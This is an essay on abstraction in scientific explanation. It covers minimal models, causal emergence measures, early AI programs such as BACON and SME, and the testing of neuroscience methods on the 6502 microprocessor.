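*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) made the more radical claim that some models explain systems they have little in common with. One example was a computer model in which particles hop around a grid and collide according to a few simple rules. Real fluids are not like that, but the model reproduces the way they flow. Another example, R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females, includes almost no detail about actual animals. If 100 males and 300 females have 1,200 young together, the males average twelve offspring each and the females four, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who produce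 sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the proportion of males will rise until the advantage is gone.

Batterman and Rice argue that such a model is explanatory because of a separate demonstration that the details it leaves out make no difference. In physics, this demonstration often uses renormalization, a method of repeatedly averaging over small-scale detail to see which features survive.

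Adding up random numbers has a similar effect and is easier to follow. The numbers can come from any source, as long as they are independent and have an average of zero and a finite spread. If you add them in pairs and divide each sum by √2, the spread stays the same. Each round of this also divides the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, by √2. After ten rounds, each result combines 1,024 of the original numbers and the skewness is 1/32 of what it was. Other differences from a bell curve shrink too, so the results approach a bell curve with the original spread. This explains why so many unrelated quantities follow a bell curve, by showing that the differences between them disappear as the numbers are added.

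Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, replied that renormalization alone cannot answer all the questions Batterman and Rice wanted it to answer, including why very different fluids or populations have features in common. He also denied that a minimal model can explain something only if those questions are answered. Fisher's case supports him on the second point, because the argument shares a crucial feature with real populations, that every offspring has one father and one mother, and this is enough to explain the balance in one species of deer. Showing that other details are irrelevant answers the separate question of why the same balance occurs in animals as different as deer and beetles.

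In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik connected these disputes to the aim of science, which in her view is understanding more than truth. She held that people understand something by grasping a causal pattern in it. Any real event belongs to many such patterns, so two researchers can give different good explanations of it, each with its own idealizations. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* groups her account with others that justify an idealized model by its accuracy about the causes that matter. The paper proposes that a model can instead be justified by belonging to the same universality class as the real system. A universality class is a group of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite their physical differences. Under either account, a scientist needs a way to tell which details matter.

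### Two tests for an omission

In 1992 Stephen Yablo described a pigeon named Sophie that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. When someone shows her a scarlet triangle, she pecks. Yablo argued that she pecks because the triangle is red rather than because it is scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. "Because it is coloured" would leave out too much, since she would have ignored a blue one. A cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it includes what the effect required and nothing more.

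A less specific answer can be more informative, because leaving detail out of the "if" part of a generalization makes the whole statement stronger. "If a thing is red, Sophie pecks at it" is more informative than "if a thing is scarlet, Sophie pecks at it", because it covers every scarlet thing and many other things too. In a simple description, leaving out the same detail has the opposite effect, since "the triangle was red" gives less information about the triangle than "the triangle was scarlet".

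Proportionality can favor explanations that merely list unrelated causes. If Sophie also pecks whenever someone tickles her, then "she saw something red or someone tickled her" fits her pecking better than "she saw something red", but few people would call it the better explanation. As with Fodor's list of physical events that count as payments, the items have nothing in common except their effect. The test is therefore most useful for choosing between explanations that are already reasonable.

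James Woodward's criterion, conditional irrelevance, applies more directly to models with many variables. Under this criterion, a scientist does well to leave out variables if changing them makes no further difference to the effect once the values of the kept variables are fixed. The gas law comes very close to meeting this standard. Once the temperature, volume and number of molecules are fixed, the positions and speeds of individual molecules make almost no difference to the pressure. There are exceptions, such as when every molecule is in the left half of the box, but the chance of that in a litre of air is one in 2^N, where N is the number of molecules.

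Total cholesterol is a standard example of an abstraction that fails. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used it in 2004. It combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. Suppose LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Two patients with the same total could then have different risks, and a drug that lowers the total could help or harm depending on which kind it removes. Measuring the total more precisely would not solve this problem, because the total combines things with different effects.

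Section 1 proposed a test of whether a network can be described by its ten most active neurons, which is to hold those ten fixed, vary the others and see whether the output changes. Woodward's criterion makes that test precise. Researchers who study neural networks have since included a related requirement in their definition of causal abstraction.

### Patterns as short descriptions

In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett asked whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way of talking about people. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every data point. Unlike the two earlier tests, this one could yield a number.

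Dennett illustrated this with pictures of black and white blocks to which a computer had added different amounts of noise. Listing the dots in a 900-dot picture one by one takes 900 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Another way to describe the picture is to state the rule for the blocks and then specify which dots break it. With the best possible code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 bits if 10% are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are wrong. At 50% they take the full 900 bits, and there is no longer any pattern to find. So a pattern can be real even if a quarter of the data contradicts it. Dennett also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, and that both patterns could be real.

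A short description of data can be useless for prediction. For example, a hundred coin tosses may happen to contain long runs of heads, which makes them easy to summarize but doesn't help predict the next toss. James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore required that a real pattern also be *projectible*, meaning it must support predictions beyond the data already recorded (Dewhurst, 2020, *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*).

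All of this is compatible with reductionism. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes the default reductionist view that coarse descriptions are useful only because people and computers have limited capacity. On this view, compressing a detailed description may preserve all its information but cannot add any.

### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, challenged that position with a measure called effective information. It is meant to capture how much difference the state of a system makes to what happens next. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is then

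EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state set by the experimenter),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, then H is the sum of p × log₂(1/p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a system with four states, which behaves like a faulty fan with three speeds and an off setting. While the fan is running, it switches every minute to one of the three speeds at random, possibly the same one. If it is off, it stays off.

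1. Set the fan to each of its four states a quarter of the time. A minute later, each state again has a probability of a quarter, so the uncertainty is 2 bits.
2. If the experimenter had set the fan to one of its speeds, there are three equally likely outcomes and the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the experimenter had switched it off, there is no uncertainty.
3. The average of these is ¾ × 1.585, or 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.
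4. Now group the three speeds together as "on". Set the fan to on half the time and to off the other half. The uncertainty is 1 bit, and knowing what the experimenter did removes all of it. The effective information is 1 bit.

The coarse description scores higher, which Hoel and his colleagues call causal emergence. The gap widens with more speeds. For a fan with 99 speeds, the detailed description scores 0.08 bits, while the coarse one still scores 1. The effect can occur without randomness, because the score also falls when different states lead to the same result. In a small network of logic gates with no randomness, Hoel found that the detailed description scored 2.43 bits and the best coarse one scored 3. Grouping states cannot raise the score of a system in which each state always leads to a different next state.

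### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objected that the distribution used for the coarse description should follow from the one used for the detailed description. In the fan example it doesn't, because the fan is off a quarter of the time in the detailed calculation but half the time in the coarse one. Calculating both scores under each distribution shows how much they depend on which one is used.

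| How the experimenter sets the fan | All four states | On or off |
|---|---|---|
| Each speed ¼ of the time, off ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each speed ⅙ of the time, off ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions score the same under the same schedule, so the whole gain comes from changing how often the experimenter switches the fan off. Hoel acknowledged this in 2016, and compared it with Claude Shannon's discovery that people can send messages reliably over a noisy line if they choose their signals well. Someone who wants to signal with the faulty fan should use on and off and ignore the speeds. But this is advice about how to use the fan, and someone with the detailed description could work it out too.

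Dewhurst reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Anyone who intervenes on the coarse state of a system also intervenes on its detailed state, because the coarse state cannot change unless the detailed state does. The system is the same whether effective information is calculated at the coarse or the detailed level. On this view, effective information identifies descriptions that are better for explaining and intervening, much as Dennett's criterion identifies real patterns, but no new causal power appears at the higher level.

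Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 to the even weighting because it is not a fact about the system and can favour groupings like total cholesterol. A fan with two speeds is a simpler example than theirs of the same fault. From low, it is equally likely to be on low or high a minute later. From high, it goes to low 40% of the time, stays on high 40% of the time and cuts out for good the other 20%. The detailed description scores 0.73 bits, and grouping the speeds as "on" raises this to 0.76. According to the coarse description, a running fan has a 10% chance of cutting out in the next minute, which is wrong for both speeds. Anyone who wanted to keep the fan running would need to know its speed, so the grouping fails Woodward's test despite its higher score.

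Eberhardt and Lee also showed that the best grouping can depend on how often someone takes a reading. Suppose a different fan has a 20% chance of switching to its other speed each minute and never cuts out by itself. With a reading every minute, keeping the speeds apart gives 1.10 bits and grouping them gives 1, so the speeds should stay separate. With a reading every two minutes, keeping them apart gives only 0.98 bits, so they should be grouped. This seems less damaging than their other objection, because a good coarse description may well depend on the timescale. In Simon's building, too, the differences between cubicles matter only for the first few minutes.

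### Hoel's revision

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory partly in response to such criticism. Its new measure combines how reliably causes produce their effects with how distinct those effects are. One of the measure's two versions equals the old effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. For the fan with three speeds, this version gives 0.41 (0.81/2) for the detailed description and 1 for the coarse one.

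Hoel still recommends giving every state equal weight at the level being studied. Otherwise, he argues, anyone measuring the effect of a light switch would have to weight "on" and "off" by the atoms involved in each. But the new theory no longer depends on that choice. If the fan is off a quarter of the time in both calculations, the coarse description scores 0.81, which is still higher than 0.41.

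That answers Aaronson's objection arithmetically, but the two descriptions still carry the same 0.81 bits. The coarse one scores higher only because the measure divides its figure by 1 bit, which is enough to name one of two states, and divides the detailed figure by 2 bits. One of Hoel's own examples shows this more clearly. Eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. The old measure gives 1 bit with or without grouping and so shows no emergence, which Hoel considers a mistake. The new one rises from 0.33 to 1. It measures how reliable a description is for its size, which is useful to know, but a reductionist can accept all of these figures.

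Dividing by size also hides a causal difference that Hoel himself called crucial in 2016. A light switch with two positions and a dimmer with 256 can both control their bulbs perfectly, but the switch carries 1 bit and the dimmer 8. Both score 1 on the new measure, although Hoel allows researchers to include size again when they need to choose a single level.

*Consilience in Causation* tested more than a dozen other measures of causation, from several fields, and found causal emergence with all of them. But according to Hoel, all of these measures combine the same two things, how sufficient a cause is for its effect and how necessary it is. Their agreement is therefore less convincing than agreement among Levins's models, which counted as evidence only to the extent that the models' assumptions were independent.

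Perhaps most usefully, the theory no longer looks for one best level. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) starts with the most detailed description of a system, merges states step by step until he reaches the coarsest useful one, and records how much each step adds. The more evenly the gains are spread over the steps, the higher the system's "emergent complexity". Of two otherwise similar eight-state systems, the one with structure at intermediate levels scored 2.56 bits and the one without it scored 1.67. The result still depends on the path the researcher chooses, and Hoel has not yet found a way to combine all the paths.

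Searching every grouping is also impossible for all but the smallest systems. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, eight in 4,140 and twenty in about 52 trillion. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have more than a million joint states, so Hoel estimates the gains with a mathematical shortcut instead of trying every grouping.

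## Who made the abstractions in early AI, 1976 to 1998

Any search through groupings of states, like Hoel's, starts from a list of states that someone has already drawn up. In the first decades of artificial intelligence, the program's designer usually wrote this list. In the dominant approach, now known as symbolic AI, the designer wrote down which objects existed, what properties they could have and which actions changed them. The program then searched for a sequence of actions that led to a goal.

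A standard exercise involved a monkey, a box and some bananas hanging from the ceiling. The designer might allow three places in the room, namely the door, the window and the centre, where the bananas are. The monkey starts at the door and the box at the window. The monkey can walk to another place, push the box if it is standing next to it, climb on or off the box, and grab the bananas if it is on the box in the centre. Until it has the bananas, only 12 situations are possible, nine with the monkey on the floor and three with it on the box. A program that tries every action in every situation soon finds the four steps: walk to the window, push the box to the centre, climb up and grab the bananas. The designer has left out the weight of the box, the strength of its lid and how a monkey recognizes a banana.

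### Marr's levels and Newell's

In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The second covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to turn one into the other. The third covers the physical hardware.

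Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition because addition fits what shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the cashier takes the goods should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it should end up having spent nothing. Marr held that these rules define addition, although they don't describe how a register works. A register that charged only for the most expensive item would break the rule about piles, because two £1 loaves would cost £1 together and £2 separately.

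At the lower levels, a cash register can do the same addition in different ways. It can add Arabic numerals from the right, carrying as it goes, or use Roman numerals and a different procedure, and it can do either with toothed wheels or electric circuits. This is multiple realizability again, but Marr used it to advise researchers. He thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

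Allen Newell described another level in the same year. At the knowledge level, an observer describes a system only by its goals, possible actions and knowledge, and predicts its behaviour with the single rule that it will choose an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Anyone told that the monkey wants the bananas and knows how to use a box can predict that it will fetch the box, without knowing anything about its brain. Newell accepted that such predictions are incomplete. In chess, for example, the rules alone determine which moves are best, so a player who saw every consequence of the rules would never make a mistake. The knowledge level abstracts by leaving out a system's workings, but it also idealizes by assuming that the system sees every consequence of what it knows.

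Both schemes gave researchers a reason to study thinking without studying brains. They also require someone to say correctly what the system is computing or what it knows.

### Wishful names

In April 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a paper about his field's bad habits. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists three main mistakes from it, including the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes a part of the program will do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes that the program understands, which still has to be shown. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything.

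The monkey program does badly on this test. If someone replaces "monkey", "box" and "bananas" with G1, G2 and G3, and the five actions with G4 to G8, the program still finds the same four steps. A reader of the new version could work out that it solves a small puzzle about positions, but could not tell that the puzzle involved a monkey or bananas. People who read the original version supplied that meaning themselves.

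Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 in *Dreams of AI Design*, on Read the Sequences. He mocked designs in which "knowledge" consisted of tokens with labels such as "apple", and box-and-arrow diagrams with impressive names on the boxes. His test for a real reduction of a mental ability was whether it lets someone predict what a system will do without imagining themselves in its place. A search tree passes this test for choosing chess moves, but "Lots of neurons, from which contemplation emerges" fails it, so on this view a neural network can be as empty an explanation as a well-named program. Oppenheim and Putnam tried to exclude the same fault with their invented property "Tran". McDermott's phrase returned to discussions of AI in 2025 and 2026, according to Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* (2026).

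### Brooks's chair

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, thought that the descriptions themselves were the problem, whatever they were called. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he considered a program given only two statements about chairs, that a person can sit on one and that a person can stand on one. Both are true, but chairs vary in size, shape, strength and material, and no vision program of the time could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary picture. The two statements are exactly what is needed for one problem, in which a hungry person in a room with a chair sees a banana hanging out of reach. They fit it because whoever wrote them already knew that the answer was to stand on the chair.

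Researchers decided what mattered in the room, instead of giving the program a photograph and letting it decide. Brooks called that kind of abstraction "the essence of intelligence" and complained that researchers did it themselves, leaving the program only the search. Woodward's criterion makes the complaint more exact. The description is good as long as the omitted facts make no difference. If the chair is on wheels or made of cardboard, they do, and the program cannot find that out.

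Brooks's robots had no central description of the world. One layer of circuitry steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander and a third sent it towards distant places, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its perception is tuned to the properties that matter for its task, but that there is a limit to how far it can go. Brooks did this tuning for his robots, so he still made the abstraction himself, though he had moved it from the program's sentences to the choice of sensors and layers, which may be a better place for it. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concluded that the robots had as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that their lack of central control was what set them apart.

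### How BACON found Kepler's law

BACON seemed to do more of the work itself. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed this series of programs from the late 1970s to find scientific laws in tables of numbers. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules:

- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other and examine the result.
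- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them and examine the result.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to complete one orbit. The first version of BACON received data for three invented planets. Miller and Banerjee (2025) reproduce these data in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*.

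| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet, as Kepler's third law predicts.

A later version, BACON.3, used realistic figures for the six planets that Kepler knew. Instead of the period, it received a slope s, in effect the number of degrees a planet moves round the Sun in a day, which is 4.091 for Mercury and 0.986 for the Earth. The program found that D³s² was constant, where D is the planet's distance from the Sun. If the Earth's distance is 1, Mercury's is 0.387, so D³s² is 0.387³ × 4.091², or 0.97, for Mercury and 0.986², also 0.97, for the Earth. Since s is 360 degrees divided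 by the period in days, this is Kepler's third law in another form.

### Who chose the columns

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) used BACON as an example of research that skips the hardest part of thinking, which is turning a confusing situation into a usable description. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON had only the two relevant columns of numbers. They accused BACON's developers of "20-20 hindsight" in a passage that Harkness quotes in *Salient Sentence Summary*.

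The history of Kepler's third law supports them. Heeffer recounts in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that Kepler worked on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years. He had tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, and had also tried musical intervals. The third law occurred to him on 8 March 1618, but he rejected it because of a calculation error, then returned to it on 15 May.

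In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon gave fourteen people the planetary distances and periods as unlabelled numbers and asked for a law relating them. Four found Kepler's, and a fifth came close. Simon was interested in how people search, and the result does suggest that searching for a formula takes no special genius. It also suggests that most of Kepler's difficulty came earlier, in choosing which quantities to compare, although the participants had better notation than he did.

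Heeffer found a clearer case of hindsight in optics. BACON.4 rediscovered the law of refraction, under which the sines of the incoming and refracted angles keep a fixed ratio when light passes from one material to another. The program could not consider sines by itself, so its programmers told it to examine them. Ptolemy had published a table of refraction angles in the second century, and it was the main authority for fifteen centuries. Its values for light going from air into water exactly fit a different formula, r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the incoming angle and r the refracted angle, both in degrees. At 80 degrees this gives 50, whereas the true figure is about 48. Ptolemy, or someone after him, had evidently smoothed the measurements so that the differences between successive values shrank by half a degree each time. A program that looked for patterns in the historical data would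 therefore have found this formula instead of the law of refraction.

Heeffer's other objection, that many formulas fit BACON's three planets, is weaker. His example, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10, matches all three exactly but gives Mercury a period of slightly less than zero, so real data rule it out. BACON never generated it anyway, because the program tried products and ratios first. Researchers now call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, and it can be very useful when it suits the problem. Miller and Banerjee rebuilt BACON and tested it on 27 noisy measurements obeying the gas law. Its predictions were about ten times as accurate as those of PySR, a modern program that searches a much wider range of formulas. PySR did better on larger and noisier data.

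The critics' charge does not cover everything BACON did. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported that the program could discover that a variable was irrelevant and ignore it. It could also introduce properties that nobody had listed. Langley and Zytkow describe how it studied the temperature of mixtures of water, mercury and alcohol, with no information about the liquids except their names. The results differed from liquid to liquid, so the program gave each liquid a number, such as 1.0 for water and 0.0332 for mercury, and found that the same numbers still worked when the liquids swapped places. Physicists call this property specific heat, and nobody had put it in the data.

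This was real abstraction on a small scale. But people had already decided that the experiment was about masses and temperatures, and BACON could discard an irrelevant variable only if someone had listed it. Langley and Zytkow admit that the program did not use earlier results to choose its experiments, and that it was poor at finding where a law stops holding. So the critics seem right about Kepler's law, though they would be wrong to say that BACON only searched.

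### The reply about analogies

Chalmers and his co-authors made the same criticism of the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME. SME takes two descriptions, for example of water flowing and heat flowing, and pairs up their parts so that the relations between them match. They suspected that people had written the descriptions with the analogy in mind. They also argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle, so adding a separate "representation module" would not help. Their alternative was Copycat, a program for puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", which builds its description of the letters while it looks for the analogy.

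Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defended SME in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They pointed out that physiologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the heart separately, even though the two depend heavily on each other. Simon would have called these systems nearly decomposable. The paper also describes PHINEAS, a program that used SME as a component. PHINEAS received a description of how the temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it had no theory of heat. It found an earlier case in which flowing liquid evened out two pressures, used SME to match temperature with pressure, and proposed a new process that acts on temperature as liquid flow acts on pressure. It then filled in the details and tested the idea in simulation.

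The most damaging point Forbus and colleagues made was that Copycat's designers had written by hand every link that lets one concept stand in for another, and had also set the strength of each link. Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, had raised a similar worry about the small rules Copycat uses. Forbus and colleagues counted 26 kinds of relation in Copycat and 174 in PHINEAS.

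The reply successfully rebuts the claim that perception and analogy are inseparable, and it shows that the critics' objection also applies to their own work, but it does much less to answer that objection. PHINEAS did construct an explanation that nobody had given it, but people wrote the 174 relations and described the brick by its temperature, leaving out the hiss and the steam. Forbus and colleagues called it a "fair complaint" that in some examples SME contained no knowledge of heat or water beyond the pattern of the statements about them. In those examples, SME would do no better than the monkey program if someone replaced the words with numbers.

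### Symbols as approximations

In 1988 Paul Smolensky proposed a different relation between symbols and thought. He was a connectionist, someone who modelled thinking with networks of simple units. In the networks that interested him, a pattern of activity across many units stood for coffee, and each unit stood for some detail, such as a brown liquid touching porcelain. One of his examples takes the pattern for a cup of coffee and subtracts the pattern for an empty cup. The remainder represents coffee as it is in a cup, hot and liquid with curved sides. Coffee in a tin would leave a different remainder. The remainders are similar enough that the word "coffee" summarizes them fairly, but a program with one fixed symbol for coffee would lose the differences.

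Smolensky compared symbolic rules to Newtonian mechanics, which describes large objects very well although quantum mechanics is more exact. He had worked on a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and enough time, the network produced answers that agreed with the textbook laws, so an observer could reasonably describe it as applying them. When it was hurried or given contradictory information, its answers departed from the laws in ways the laws could not predict. This resembles Schaffner's model of reduction, in which the lower-level theory also explains where the higher-level one goes wrong.

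Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in the same year that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbols explain this easily, because a symbolic system can put the same parts together in a different order. They argued that a network must either reproduce that structure, in which case it is only the hardware for a symbolic program, or leave the fact unexplained. Smolensky's position requires a third possibility, that a network can come close to the symbolic structure without matching it exactly. We can only tell whether a particular network does this by examining it.

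In the 1988 *Daedalus* issue *Artificial Intelligence*, Seymour Papert accused both camps of thinking that a mechanism common to all intelligence would explain every intelligent activity. He wrote that a theory of how life began does not explain what a tiger looks like. Similarly, we can know that a system is a network without knowing what it has learned.

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to complete statements such as "this person's aunt is ..." about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Each person was a separate input with no further description, and all the information about a person had to pass through six units. When Hinton examined the weights, he found that one of these units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. He had not included generations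 in the input. Hinton did part of the abstraction himself by choosing the people and relationships in the data, but he had to look inside the network to learn which properties it used.

With six units, he could do that by looking at a drawing of the weights. In larger networks it is much harder. Good predictions are not enough to show which abstractions a network has learned, as researchers later found when they trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, on planetary orbits.

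## What simplified models of the brain left out, from 2017

Neuroscientists also have to work out what a network does from its parts, and they can seldom check their answer independently. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried their field's standard methods on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 main transistors, which act as electrical switches. That team's simulator was accurate enough to run old video games.

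Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had more access than anyone has to an animal's brain, since they could record the state of every wire and transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and damage any transistor they chose.

They also knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn how a processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on the circuits needed to carry it out. One of these circuits adds numbers and is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A method that worked would recover at least some of this description.

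### What the methods found

The first experiment imitated studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. In 1,565 cases all three games did, and in 1,560 cases none did. Another 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 perform small steps in operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading.

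An imaginary fault shows how a general-purpose part can look specialized. The chip adds numbers in eight binary columns, the last of which is worth 128. Suppose the fault stops the chip from carrying into that column. Then 20 + 30 still gives 50, but 100 + 60 gives 32 instead of 160. A game that adds only small numbers while it starts up will run normally, but one that adds larger numbers may fail.

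Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as if it were a neuron firing, and compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as neurons in visual areas of the brain often do. They published five examples, but knew from the circuit that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The transistors' activity probably tracked brightness because both it and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

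The other methods had similar trouble.

| Method | What it found | Why that was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring, around three of the chip's small memory stores | Several "types", such as those that hold a state and those that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not show what the circuits compute |
| Looking for transistors that switch together, in a sample of 64 | Very weak correlations between most pairs, but strong patterns across the whole group | Recordings from brains look much the same, though the chip works quite differently |
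| Averaging the activity in each region, as a brain scanner does | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the decoder on the status bits | In Pitfall it missed an influence that certainly exists |
| Summarizing all 3,510 transistors with six combined signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | A clock is common to every program and reveals little about how the chip adds |

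The last method came closest, but Jonas and Kording chose the number of signals, six, by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They recognized the clock by comparing the results with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording admit that brains differ from processors. Neurons are far slower than transistors, but many more of them work at once, and each has far more inputs. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 chip. But they argue that many of these differences ought to make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of part where a brain has hundreds, it contains no randomness, and anyone can repeat an experiment on it exactly.

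Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that engineers can describe a chip module by module, but that nobody knows whether a brain has a comparable hierarchy of modules. In Simon's terms, the brain may be less nearly decomposable than the chip. If so, the kind of tidy explanation that the methods failed to find in the chip may not exist for the brain, and we would need a different standard of success.

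The chip is also an unfairly hard case in one respect. The 6502 can run any program, and the code in the game cartridge makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall, so no experiment on the transistors alone could have found a part devoted to either game. Brains do have some specialized parts. Jonas and Kording mention that destroying a single neuron in a worm or a fly can markedly change its behaviour.

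So it would be unwise to conclude that these methods must fail on brains. The false leads are more worrying than the failures. If a method picks out "brightness" transistors that have no direct role in setting brightness, it could mislead researchers in the same way about a brain or a trained network, and they would have no circuit diagram to check the result against.

Jonas and Kording thought the most obvious help would have been better theories. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They could also have learned more from the damage experiments if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game.

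In "Neuroscience Needs Behavior", published the same year, John Krakauer and four colleagues similarly argued that researchers should work out what an animal is doing, and how, before looking for the neurons responsible, much as Marr had advised. One of their examples was the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease. Behavioural experiments showed that patients could move as fast and as accurately as other people but needed more attempts to do it. They seemed unwilling to spend the effort, rather than unable to move quickly and accurately. A neuroscientist who knows this will look for circuits that regulate effort, an idea that recordings from motor neurons alone would be unlikely to suggest.

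The advice partly works for the chip too. Anyone who noticed that the games keep score would have a reason to look for a circuit that adds, but would still have to find it among 3,510 transistors.

### From reflexes to "simple cells"

Deciding what an animal is doing also involves simplification, which can be wrong. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher who trained in visual neuroscience, made this the subject of her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). One of her main historical cases is the reflex theory. When a doctor taps a patient below the knee, a sensory nerve carries a signal to the spinal cord, a motor nerve carries one back, and the leg kicks. In the early twentieth century, many scientists hoped to explain all behaviour as combinations of such reflexes, including learned reflexes.

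Charles Sherrington, who did more than anyone to establish how reflexes work, called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction" in 1906, because all parts of the nervous system are connected and none is ever completely at rest. By Levy's standard he was idealizing, because he knew that the description was false. Others took the reflex for a real component of the brain. In *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain*, Chirimuuta (2024) presents this as a trap that scientists fell into by over-simplifying.

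The reflex theorists had divided the nervous system into the wrong parts, which is a different kind of mistake from leaving the amplitude out of the pendulum formula. Thomas Graham Brown had good evidence of this by 1911. He cut the nerves that carry sensation from a cat's legs and separated its spinal cord from its brain. The cord still produced the alternating rhythm of walking, so movement did not have to begin with a stimulus even in the spinal cord, where the theory worked best.

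Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, describes two later cases from the book that follow the same pattern. In each, somebody proposed fixed elements and tried to build the whole from them. Neuroscientists explained early vision by "simple cells", each of which responds to an edge at a fixed angle in a fixed place. Critics complained that researchers had found these cells mainly in animals that were anaesthetized or not behaving. Neuroscientists also explained movement by motor cortex cells that each stood for a basic movement, until critics argued that the basic unit was a whole population of cells.

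Chirimuuta calls her general conclusion haptic realism, after the sense of active touch. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* she argues that scientists learn about things by handling and reshaping them, so the results depend partly on what the scientists did. They breed laboratory animals in which certain causes are easier to see, and build models that stand in for systems too complicated to follow. She thinks the brain is real, but that the patterns researchers find in these simplified versions are not simply there in nature to be discovered.

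In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Haueis summarizes several replies. Zoe Drayson accepts that neuroscientists gain knowledge by interfering with brains for practical reasons, but denies that this stops the results from being true of the brain itself. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues point to a tension between saying that brains really have neurons and saying that neurons are also patterns the investigator creates.

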